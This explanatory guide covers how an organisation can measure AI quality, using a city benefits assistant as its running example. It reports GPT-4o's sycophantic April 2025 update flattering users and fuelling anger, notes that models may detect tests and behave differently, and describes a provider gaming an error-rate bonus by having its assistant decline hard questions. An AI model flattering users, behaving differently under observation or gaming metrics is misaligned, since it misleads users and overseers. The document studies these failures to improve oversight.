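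The inspectors complained that VA had no reliable way of finding out whether the tools had harmed patients, though they did not report harm to any particular patient. VA agreed with two of their three recommendations, agreed in principle with the other, and set April 2027 as the target date for all three. Much of what it promised is more guidance, although the guidance is supposed to require performance assessments and ongoing monitoring. The National Center for Patient Safety also plans to add an AI category to the reporting system, which should make incidents easier to find. To get an error rate, VA would still have to mark AI-written records and have clinicians check a sample of them.

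### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had much more data than VA and tested its models extensively, but it made a related mistake. Its public Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, or trying to please users at the expense of honesty. But when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, in April 2025, the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

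OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed review. Tests on prepared sets of questions generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test tracked sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI decided to trust the good results over the testers' unease.

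The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A reviewer could have read the Model Spec closely that Friday and found no sign of the problem, because the document discouraged sycophancy whichever version of the model OpenAI released. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" and that it also needed strong evaluations. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over such behaviour even when the metrics looked good.

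That last promise matters because OpenAI had plenty of measurements, but most were of things other than sycophancy, such as whether users liked the model. People sometimes like a model that agrees with them, so a sycophantic model may even be more likely than a balanced one to get high approval. If so, the good A/B results were weak evidence that the model was sycophantic, but OpenAI treated them as a reason to release it.

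The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI used to train the model, and the company looked at the same kind of ratings in its A/B tests. A model trained partly on users' approval is likely to be rated well, so the ratings were a poor independent check on its behaviour.

All this comes from OpenAI, which called its explanation of the causes an early assessment. The company may have been wrong about how much the ratings contributed. Its admission that no release test covered sycophancy is easier to believe, since it had little reason to invent something embarrassing.

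### How many hospitals check their own AI

VA and OpenAI are only two organisations, and both cases became public because something had gone wrong. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader picture, using answers from hospitals across the US to the American Hospital Association's yearly survey on information technology. Predictive AI estimates such things as a patient's risk of returning to hospital, and 71% of hospitals used it as part of their electronic health records in 2024. The table shows how many of those hospitals reported evaluating it.

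| What the hospital evaluated | At least a few models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance or impact after deployment | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The last row, on evaluation after deployment, is the closest to ongoing measurement. 79% of hospitals reported doing this evaluation and 18% did not know, which leaves only about 3% that reported doing none. The 18% did not know even though the survey had asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology.

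The survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Only 3% of hospitals chose "none of the above", so about 97% could name at least one responsible person or committee. Even if all of the 58% of hospitals that monitored all or most of their models named somebody, about 93% of the others must have done so too for the total to reach 97%. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most about 1.1, so knowing that a hospital has assigned responsibility for evaluation barely helps to predict whether it monitors most of its models.

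The hospitals' answers are closer to statements of policy than to measurements. The 2025 version of the questionnaire (AHA, 2025) asks what share of its models a hospital has evaluated with its own data, with answers from "all models" to "none". It doesn't ask what the hospital found, how it checked or how often. A hospital that evaluated each model once, two years ago, could tick "all models". Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences such as size and location but could not adjust for diligence, so the true rates may well be lower.

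They may also be out of date. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded appointments, which is what Ambient AI Scribe does at VA. The 2025 questionnaire also asked hospitals how many of their generative AI tools they had evaluated, but Richwine and colleagues analysed adoption rather than evaluation.

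### What a policy contributes

An error rate is hard to judge without a limit on what is acceptable. Eight wrong answers in 753 would meet a 2% limit but not a 0.5% limit. Writing the limit down beforehand keeps the city from choosing one to fit the result. OpenAI's written rules helped it in a similar way. Users seemed to like the new GPT-4o, so the company might have found it harder to call the update a failure without a stated position on sycophancy.

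A policy can also assign responsibility for measurement. At VA, the people who introduced the chat tools had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety, whose AI lead could recall only one meeting about AI with the department's Digital Health Office. A policy that made the center responsible for checking a sample of AI-written notes would not itself have measured anything, but someone would have had to look for a way to find those notes and would probably have discovered that there wasn't one.

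Officers cannot measure compliance with a policy that says "The assistant will provide accurate information" because it doesn't specify what to count. They would know what to check if it said "At most 2% of cases may contain a materially wrong eligibility answer, as judged each month by benefits officers from a random sample." The policy should also name the person who must act when the result is over the limit.

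The lack of a policy can be more informative than its presence. In the invented figures above, 5 of every 100 cities that met the limit had no policy, compared with 10 of every 100 that missed it. Learning that a city has no policy therefore halves the odds that it meets its limit, while learning that it has one raises them by only about 6%. Reviewers have good reason to ask for the document, and to keep asking questions after they receive it.

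Some duties concern only documents, such as the AI Act's requirement to have a monitoring plan. If a regulator asks whether such a plan exists, the plan itself is the right evidence, and scored answers cannot replace it.

Design evidence can also be strong when the design makes a failure impossible. If the benefits assistant has no connection to the database of residents' records, an engineer can inspect the configuration and conclude that no trick question will extract a record from that database. Someone should still check from time to time that no connection has been added. But no comparable setting makes a language model's eligibility answers correct, so the city has to check the answers.

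### When measurement becomes paperwork

A sceptical official might reply that measurement can be as empty as a policy. An office can produce a monthly dashboard that nobody reads, or choose its samples to look good, and the figures will still appear precise.

This objection is fair, and VA came close to providing an example. Suppose the department had announced that its safety system had recorded no incidents involving AI. That figure would have looked like a measurement, but the form had no AI category, so the count would probably have been close to zero whether the chat tools were safe or dangerous. Its likelihood ratio would therefore have been near 1, like that of a policy.

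The same arithmetic can show how much a lack of trust weakens the evidence. The ratio of 138,000 to 1 for the city's sample holds only if the officers chose the answers at random and scored them honestly. If there is a 1% chance that somebody arranged the exercise to look just as good whatever the true error rate, perhaps by leaving out the complicated cases, the ratio falls to about 100 to 1. This is because, if the true rate were 4%, manipulation would be by far the most likely explanation for finding only 8 errors. If the chance of manipulation is 50%, the ratio falls to 2 to 1.

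At that point, checking more answers would hardly help the city, and it would do better to let an outsider test the process. The reviewer could draw a fresh sample from the stored conversations, or ask a different officer to score some of the same answers without seeing the first scores. Both checks need the records behind the figure, so those records matter as much as the figure itself. If the results agree, manipulation becomes less likely and the original figure becomes stronger evidence. Reducing the chance of manipulation from 50% to 1% raises the ratio from 2 to about 100, with no answers added to the original sample. A policy can't be checked this way, because a second reading will only find the same words.

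A reviewer can also ask whether the metric has ever shown a bad result and how people responded. OpenAI could point to its monitoring after release, which led it to withdraw an update within days. A reviewer would have reason to ask more questions if a city's error rate had stayed at exactly 1% for three years, despite several changes to benefit rules and a new language model.

Measurement also takes more staff time than a policy. If an officer needs five minutes to check an answer, 753 answers take about 63 hours, or roughly eight working days a month. VA's leaders were right that oversight can waste time, and these hours would be wasted if nobody used the results. If the city cannot measure everything in its policy, it can follow NIST's advice to start with the most significant risks and document the ones it leaves unmeasured.

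## Turning each criterion into a metric and a limit

Two officers could apply the same 2% limit to the same month of conversations and still report different error rates. One might count every conversation, while the other leaves out those unrelated to eligibility. They might also disagree about whether a vague answer counts as wrong. To prevent this, the city has to write down exactly how to compute its metric before anyone looks at the results.

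Social scientists have long had the same trouble with concepts such as democracy and ideology. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow their four-level scheme: the broad concept with all its possible meanings, an explicit definition, the instruments (such as scoring guides), and the measurements. AI researchers often jump from the broad concept straight to an instrument, which makes it hard to know what the resulting number measures. A separate definition also lets more people take part. A welfare adviser who cannot read the scoring code can still object that the definition ignores answers that wrongly discourage people from applying.

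### From a harm to a number

The table gives the procedure in order, with invented entries for the city.

| Step | The city's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the harm | A resident loses money by following a wrong answer |
| 2. Define the countable event | A conversation in which at least one eligibility answer is wrong under that day's rules, by enough to change whether the resident should claim or to misstate the amount by more than $20 a month |
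| 3. Fix the denominator | All conversations in which the assistant gave an eligibility answer |
| 4. Choose the time window | A calendar month, with a separate figure for the week after any rule change |
| 5. Set the limit and confidence level | At most 2%, with 95% confidence |
| 6. Name who acts on a breach | The head of the benefits office, within two working days |

Starting from the harm keeps the city from counting whatever is easiest to count. The event must be defined clearly enough that two officers reading the same conversation would nearly always agree on whether it happened. "Materially wrong" is too vague for that, so the city adds the $20 threshold. The figure is arbitrary, but officers can apply it more consistently than the word "materially."

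The choice of denominator can decide whether the assistant passes. Suppose that 40,000 of the month's 100,000 conversations include an eligibility answer, and that 1,500 of those contain a material error. That is 3.75% of the eligibility conversations but only 1.5% of all conversations, because the other 60,000 are about opening hours and similar topics. Counting all conversations would therefore bring the assistant under its 2% limit even though its answers hadn't improved. It would also raise the number of conversations with errors allowed each month from 800 to 2,000.

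A monthly window can hide a bad week. If the error rate were 1% for three weeks and rose to 5% in the fourth after a rule change, the monthly average would be only 2%, assuming the weeks were equally busy. A daily window would be too short, because officers could check only a few dozen conversations a day and the measured rate would depend mostly on chance.

The confidence level matters when a result is close to the limit, as in the earlier sample with 10 errors in 500 conversations, where the interval included rates above and below 2%. The city has to decide beforehand how to treat such a result. It could assume that the assistant meets the limit until a sample shows otherwise, which spares the provider false alarms. Or it could require evidence that the rate is at or below 2%, which protects residents but means checking more conversations. The city in this example chooses the second option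 to protect residents.

The last entry should also give the named person authority to act. NIST suggests deciding in advance how to respond to an alert, such as with extra human review or a warning to users. For example, the head of the benefits office might be allowed to switch off answers about one benefit without waiting for the provider to agree.

### Metrics for each characteristic

The same procedure works for the other characteristics. Most fairness metrics compare one of the figures below between groups, for example the error rate in Spanish with the error rate in English.

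| Characteristic | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Error rate | Cases with a materially wrong answer ÷ cases with an eligibility answer |
| Reliability | Calibration error | Average gap between stated confidence and share correct |
| Safety | Harmful-output rate | Crisis conversations without a referral to emergency help ÷ all crisis conversations |
| Security | Attack success rate | Attack goals that testers reached within K tries ÷ attack goals they attempted |
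| Privacy | Leakage rate | Planted records that testers extracted ÷ planted records they tried to extract |
| Explainability | Explanation match rate | Explanations that fit the system's behaviour ÷ explanations tested |
| Accountability | On-time appeal rate | Appeals answered by their deadline ÷ appeals that fell due |

Calibration applies to systems that report how confident they are in each answer. Of the answers that come with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, sort results into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct results:

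calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose officers label 1,000 of the assistant's answers. Its average confidence was 99% on 900 of them, of which 891 were right, and 95% on the other 100, of which 89 were right. The error rate is 20 in 1,000, exactly at the limit. The calibration error is only 0.1 × 6 percentage points, or 0.6 points, but the less confident answers were wrong 11% of the time. If the city passed those to an officer, the error rate among the rest would be 1%.

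This works only because the errors cluster where confidence is lower. An assistant that reported 98% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated at this error rate, but its confidence scores would not help anyone find the mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence.

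The safety failure rate also depends heavily on the denominator. If 50 residents in a month are in danger and the assistant fails to direct 10 of them to emergency help, it fails in 20% of crisis conversations but only 0.01% of all conversations.

Security testers attack the system on purpose and report how often they succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that "attack success rate" is a misleading name. It usually means the share of attack goals that testers reached, and testers may count a goal as reached if any one of many tries worked. If each try has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

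1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. One published comparison gave an attack method 392 tries per goal and its rival only one, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 plain requests, with no attack technique, to an older model, Llama 2. With 50 tries per request and settings that made the answers more varied, they got a success rate of 83%. An earlier study had reported 31% for single tries. The city should therefore specify the number of tries, K, in its metric, perhaps setting it to the number that a persistent resident might make.

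The judge can also distort the comparison. In one example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successful attacks on one system and undercounts them on the other.

To measure leakage, testers can plant records of invented residents in a copy of the assistant's data and try to extract them. They first have to decide what counts as a leak. Wallach and colleagues describe similar decisions for models that reproduce their training data, such as how long a passage must be to count and whether a translation counts. For the city, a surname with a benefit amount would count as a leak, but a surname alone might not.

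An explanation can sound right and have little to do with how the system reached its answer. NIST recommends testing explanations for fidelity, among other properties. Suppose the assistant tells a resident that she does not qualify because her income is above the ceiling. A tester can ask the same question again with an income just below the ceiling. If the answer is still no, the explanation fails. The tester should choose cases in which the resident fails only one condition, because someone who also lives outside the city should be refused at either income.

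The on-time rate for appeals has to include unanswered appeals in the denominator. If 100 appeals fall due and staff answer 60 on time, 10 late and 30 not at all, the rate is 60%. Dividing by only the 70 answered appeals would give 86%. NIST also suggests analysing how appeals turn out, which matters because staff could score 100% by promptly rejecting every appeal.

### Agents that take actions

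An agent takes actions as well as answering questions. If the city let its assistant submit applications and change addresses, a mistake could alter a resident's records before anyone had read the conversation.

Success rate alone describes an agent poorly. An agent that always completes the same 60% of its tasks is much easier to manage than one that completes any given task 60% of the time, because staff can take over the tasks it always fails. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions, that distinguish such agents. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

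| Dimension | What testers do | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task several times | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is a task's share of successful runs; similarity of the actions taken; similarity of their order; stability of cost and time |
| Robustness | Repeat the tasks with faulty tools, altered data formats or reworded instructions | For each change, accuracy after it ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
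| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | 1 − calibration error; discrimination; 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², based on the Brier score |
| Safety | Have a model judge look for broken rules | Share of tasks without a violation; 1 − average severity of violations, where low counts 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1 |

The predictable agent scores 1 on the first formula, since p is always 0 or 1. The unpredictable one scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. But the formula gives erratic agents scores that are too high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, not 0. The robustness ratio can also mislead, because an agent that completes half its tasks in both conditions gets a perfect score.

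The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), one with 165 general assistant tasks and the other with 26 airline customer service tasks. The models became substantially more accurate over that period, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and hardly any on the general tasks.

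Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but on the general tasks they had become no better at telling their successes from their failures. The newest models broke fewer rules. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which should worry anyone who plans to let an agent handle benefits.

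Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the customer service set is small because other researchers had found errors in 24 of its original 50 tasks. The team also used only one agent design per benchmark, so the city's own agent could do better or worse. The city can therefore reuse the method more safely than the scores. Because real residents do not submit the same request five times, the city could run such tests every month on a copy of the system with invented residents. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum scores before an agent leaves its pilot, and stricter minimums for agents whose actions nobody reviews.

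### Where limits come from

A sensible starting point for a limit is how well people do the same work. NIST suggests comparing AI systems with human performance and with simpler systems. If the city checked its officers' telephone answers by the same rules and found 3% materially wrong, a 2% limit would require the assistant to be more accurate than the officers. The comparison is not entirely fair, because officers probably make scattered mistakes, while an assistant that has misread a rule may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

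The city can also compare each release with the previous version, even if nobody has measured the officers' performance. But if each release is allowed to be 0.3 percentage points worse than the last, five releases could add 1.5 points to the error rate, so the city should also compare each release with a fixed baseline.

The cost of errors gives a more direct answer. If a correct answer saves $4 of staff time, and a materially wrong one costs the resident and the city $150 between them, the savings equal the losses at an error rate of

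4 ÷ (4 + 150) ≈ 2.6%

A limit of 2% leaves a small margin. The calculation still requires judgment, because somebody has to estimate the two costs. Residents would bear most of the losses while the city kept the savings, so a limit at the break-even point could be unfair even if the calculation were correct.

Severe failures need separate limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is far stricter than any limit anyone would set for seat-back screen failures. The city might accept a 2% failure rate for eligibility answers but require an investigation each time the assistant failed a resident in danger.

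### Why one trust score hides failures

A city with a dozen metrics will probably want to combine them, since a single number is easier to watch. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) defends a "trustworthiness level function" that merges many requirements into one signal. It would help people follow a complex system over time and judge whether an updated system is still the one that passed its original assessment.

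A combined score is also easier to misread than separate metrics. Suppose seven metrics, including one for privacy, each stand at 98 out of 100, and the privacy metric then falls to 70. The average drops only to 94, and a manager who watched only the average could miss a serious leak. A combined score can hide a serious problem even within one characteristic. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor one in 4%. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure rare disasters.

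Ferrario's scenarios illustrate the danger. In a hospital, a system that sorts emergency patients stays accurate while its explanations become useless, so a score weighted mostly towards accuracy would barely fall. In an airport tender, a vendor charges more for one of two face recognition systems because it has a higher index of "system operational adequacy". The index is higher because the system is faster, but the buyers consider the extra speed irrelevant because passengers are standing in a queue anyway.

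*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) combines results without averaging them. It reduces each piece of evidence to a pass or a fail and carries the results upwards, from single claims to systems and whole organisations. A failed control can invalidate the claim it supports, so good results elsewhere need not hide the failure. But reducing results to pass or fail loses detail, since error rates of 2.1% and 20% are both fails. The city could keep the detail and still make failures visible with a single page that lists every criterion, its limit and its latest figure, with the breaches at the top.

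### Whether the metric captures the criterion

Validity is the extent to which a metric captures what it is supposed to capture. A metric can be precise without being valid. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of classing a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Everyone would get the same count, but it would not show how many responses were actually undesirable.

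Real failures of validity are less obvious. One published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. They judged seven others borderline and two harmless, but a model that answered any of these could look unsafe.

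Benchmark designers often don't show that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% defined what was being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The paper recommends breaking a broad concept into components and measuring each separately.

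*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in a similar order. But for safety concepts, the rankings often agreed only weakly. Some of the benchmarks may be poor, or words such as "bias" may cover several different things.

In their results, the accuracy score from BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. It is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model. If a provider gave the city a good BBQ score, it might mostly be evidence that the model reasons well.

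The city can test its own metric in similar ways. Months with more wrong answers should have more successful appeals, and residents who received answers that officers marked as wrong should have their claims rejected more often than others. If the scores varied with the length or politeness of the answers instead, the officers would probably be grading style. The city should also check that the sample covers every benefit residents ask about, including the ones that are tedious to check. Wallach and colleagues advise repeating such checks whenever an organisation uses a metric in a new context, so the city would have to repeat them if it extended the assistant to local taxes.

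### When the metric becomes a target

Even a valid metric tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people have a reason to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. NIST warns that people can game measurements. Rabanser and colleagues say the same of their own metrics, and add that good scores could then create a false sense of security. OpenAI had a version of this problem with GPT-4o, when it used the same kind of user ratings to train the model and to judge it.

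Suppose the city pays its provider a bonus for keeping the error rate under 2%, and the true rate is 3%, or 1,200 errors in 40,000 cases. The provider could make the assistant decline the 8,000 hardest questions, which account for 720 of the errors. The remaining 32,000 cases would contain 480 errors, a rate of 1.5%, so the provider would collect its bonus while 8,000 residents left without an answer. The provider could also lower the measured rate by making the assistant's answers vaguer, because an officer can hardly mark "you may be eligible" as wrong.

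A second metric makes this harder. The city could require the assistant to give a definite answer to at least 90% of eligibility questions, which would expose the trick because the provider's figure would be 80%. The city should not set this requirement too high, because some questions do belong with an officer. It could also choose the sample after the month has ended and track something the provider cannot easily influence, such as rejected claims. If the error rate halves but rejected claims do not fall, the city should review the conversations again before it pays.

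### Recording what cannot be measured

Some harms don't show up in the records. A resident who finds the assistant's tone humiliating may close the window and never make a claim, and her conversation would look like that of someone who got what she needed. An average star rating would be a poor substitute for a metric, because she would have left without giving one.

For risks like this, NIST suggests other ways of keeping track, including research with users, meetings with affected communities, a route for correcting faulty outputs, and bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find faults. It also suggests identifying who is responsible for the tracking. The city's record might look like this:

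| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The assistant treats residents with respect |
| Why there is no metric | Residents who feel humiliated may leave without complaining |
| Metric considered | Average star rating, rejected because it leaves out those residents |
| Other evidence | Interviews with 20 residents every three months, arranged through welfare charities |
| Person responsible | The city's customer service manager |
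| Next review | June 2027, or after any change of language model |

If several residents object in interviews to the same kind of sentence, the city can define that kind of sentence as an event and start counting it.

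## Collecting the records: logs, sampling and tools

To calculate the error rate for March, the city needs a record of what the assistant told residents that month and a fair way to choose which answers to check. The software has to start saving conversations before March begins, because unsaved conversations can't be recovered.

### From a conversation to a reported figure

Suppose a resident asks the assistant whether she can claim housing support. The software logs the conversation in a file, recording the question, the answer and details such as the time, then copies the entry into long-term storage. At the end of the month, a program draws a sample that includes her conversation. A benefits officer scores the answer as materially wrong. Another program calculates the share of checked answers that were wrong and its confidence interval, then posts both on a dashboard, a web page of current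 figures. If the result breaches the limit, the program also sends an alert to the head of the benefits office.

Many monitoring systems leave out the officer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that engineers who lack reference labels track drift in a system's inputs and outputs instead. The city could track the share of questions about housing every hour at almost no cost. A sudden rise would suggest that something had changed, but it wouldn't show whether the answers were still right.

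A fault early in data collection can make the final figure wrong without causing an error message. Suppose the assistant handles 40,000 eligibility conversations in a month, but the log holds only 38,800 because the software fails to save conversations that time out. If 1% of the saved conversations contain a material error, the rate for the whole month could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%, depending on how many of the missing 1,200 also contain one. The city can detect the gap by comparing the number of stored records with the number of conversations that residents started. Staff should also send a test alert occasionally, in case the person meant to receive it has changed jobs.

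### What each record needs

The benefits assistant looks up passages from the council's rules before it answers, and it can send figures to the city's benefit calculator. Its records therefore need to include more than the question and the answer.

| Field | Example | What the city cannot work out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and conversation number | 3 March, 10:14, number 48213 | Which benefit rules applied, and whether errors rose in a particular week |
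| Model version, prompt version and settings | The exact model version, and version 12 of the provider's standing instructions | Whether errors rose after a change to the system |
| Input | "Can I claim housing support if I work part-time?" | Whether the answer was right, and whether the questions are drifting |
| Retrieved material | The passage on income ceilings | Whether the assistant misread the rule or found an outdated one |
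| Tool calls | The figures sent to the calculator, and its result | Whether the assistant entered the wrong income or the calculator was faulty |
| Output | The full answer, as the resident saw it | Any error rate at all |
| User action | The resident asked for an officer | How often people rephrase, give up or seek help |
| Later outcome | The housing office rejected her claim | Whether wrong answers were followed by failed claims |

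The version field needs to record the model's settings as well as its name. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly on a set of puzzle games. OpenAI then let the model keep its earlier reasoning and turned on compaction, which shortens a long history so the model can keep working. The score tripled, although the model was the same. If a provider changed such settings and the city had logged only the model's name, the assistant would seem to have improved or deteriorated for no reason.

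A provider can also change the model behind a name. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published earlier. The city should therefore log the most specific version number its provider offers.

The later outcome is the hardest field to fill because it may arrive after months, in a different database, and somebody has to match it to the right conversation. The assistant could give each resident a reference number to quote on the claim form. But a resident whom the assistant wrongly told not to claim will probably never fill in the form, so the most harmful mistakes may leave no outcome to record.

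### Fixed tests and live samples

The city can score answers the assistant gave in real conversations, or it can write a fixed set of benefits questions with agreed answers and ask the assistant those questions every week.

Because the questions in a fixed set stay the same, a lasting fall in the score points to a change in the system. A rise in errors in real conversations is harder to interpret, because the mix of questions can change too. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of simple questions wrong and 6% of complicated ones. If complicated questions grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the error rate rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, although the assistant has not changed. But residents are still getting more wrong answers, which the 2% limit is meant to protect them from, so the official figure should come from real conversations. The fixed test can help explain why that figure moved.

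Good results on a fixed test may not mean that people would accept the work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined a benchmark on which AI systems fix software faults and an automatic grader checks the results. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of some of that software to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to use them. They would have rejected many changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently, which is another reason to use both test results and records from deployment.

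Small changes in performance take longer to detect with small test sets. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an outside tracker that gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, 50 coding tasks a day. The pass rate has to move by about 14 percentage points in one day to count as a statistically significant change. Over four weeks, the tracker collects 1,400 results, which is enough for a move of 2.3 points to be significant.

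When the council changes a benefit rule, officers have to update the agreed answers in the fixed question set and note the date, or the assistant's correct answers will be marked wrong. The city should also withhold the questions from the assistant's provider, which could otherwise tune the assistant to them.

### Choosing which conversations to check

In a simple random sample, every eligibility conversation has the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate for the month. A program can draw the sample with a random number generator. If the city stores the generator's starting value (the seed) and the list of conversations, a reviewer can reproduce the sample.

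The month's 100,000 conversations include 40,000 about eligibility. A program could pick these out, but any it missed could never enter the sample. It is safer to sample from all 100,000 and have officers discard conversations about other topics, such as opening hours. They would have to open about 1,900 conversations to get 753 eligibility answers, but they could discard most of the others in seconds.

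A random sample may contain too few cases of a particular kind. If 4,000 of the 40,000 conversations are about housing, a random sample of 800 will include only about 80 of them. In stratified sampling, the city divides the conversations into groups and samples each group separately. It might check 400 housing conversations and 400 others, and find 20 errors in the housing conversations (5%) and 4 in the others (1%).

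Adding the two groups together would give 24 errors in 800, or 3%, which is too high because housing makes up half the sample but only a tenth of the conversations. To correct this, the city multiplies each group's error rate by its share of all eligibility conversations:

error rate = (4,000 ÷ 40,000) × 5% + (36,000 ÷ 40,000) × 1% = 1.4%

Risk-weighted sampling gives a conversation a higher chance of selection when a mistake in it seems more likely or more harmful. Suppose a program marks 2,000 conversations as risky, perhaps because the assistant told a resident not to claim. Each of these has a 20% chance of selection, and each of the other 38,000 has a 1% chance, so officers will check about 780 conversations. Suppose they find 40 errors among the risky conversations they check and 4 among the others they check.

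Each wrong answer now has to count for 1 divided by its chance of selection. An error among the risky conversations counts as 5, and an error among the others counts as 100:

estimated errors = 40 ÷ 0.20 + 4 ÷ 0.01 = 600

This is 1.5% of the 40,000 conversations, while the unadjusted rate in the sample is 5.6%. The method found 44 errors for the officers to learn from, but its estimate of the overall rate is unstable, because two more errors among the ordinary conversations would have raised it to 2%. The city could use a random sample for the official figure and a separate risk-weighted sample to look for serious mistakes.

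The correction works only if every conversation has some chance of being selected and the city records that chance at the time of the draw. If officers check only the conversations that a program has marked as risky, they cannot estimate the error rate for the rest from those checks.

### How three faults got past Anthropic's tests

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults worsened some answers from Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, explains what went wrong and why the company took so long to find out.

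The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic started sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers it was preparing for much longer texts. At first this happened to 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

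On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured servers that run on Google's TPU chips. Some English answers then contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some computer code contained obvious errors. Another update exposed a fault in the software that translates programs for those chips. A language model normally chooses its next word from a list of probable ones. This fault sometimes dropped the most probable word from the list, so the same request could work once and fail the next time.

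Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations and testing updates on small groups before wide release, but it gives several reasons why this was not enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may miss the damage. The evaluations were also noisy, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with its recent changes and did not immediately suspect the one it had made that day. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that on September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic reported that it had identified the root causes. It linked to its full explanation five days later.

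The share of requests also made the first fault look smaller than it was for users. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If messages were independent and only 0.8% were misrouted, somebody who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. But a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some people had a much worse experience than the average suggests. The city could measure this by recording a code for each resident and counting affected residents as well as affected conversations.

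A random sample of live answers would probably have missed the first fault in its early weeks. In a sample of 753, about six answers would have come from the wrong servers, and not all of those would have been bad. Anthropic would have had a much better chance of finding the fault if it had compared answers across server types.

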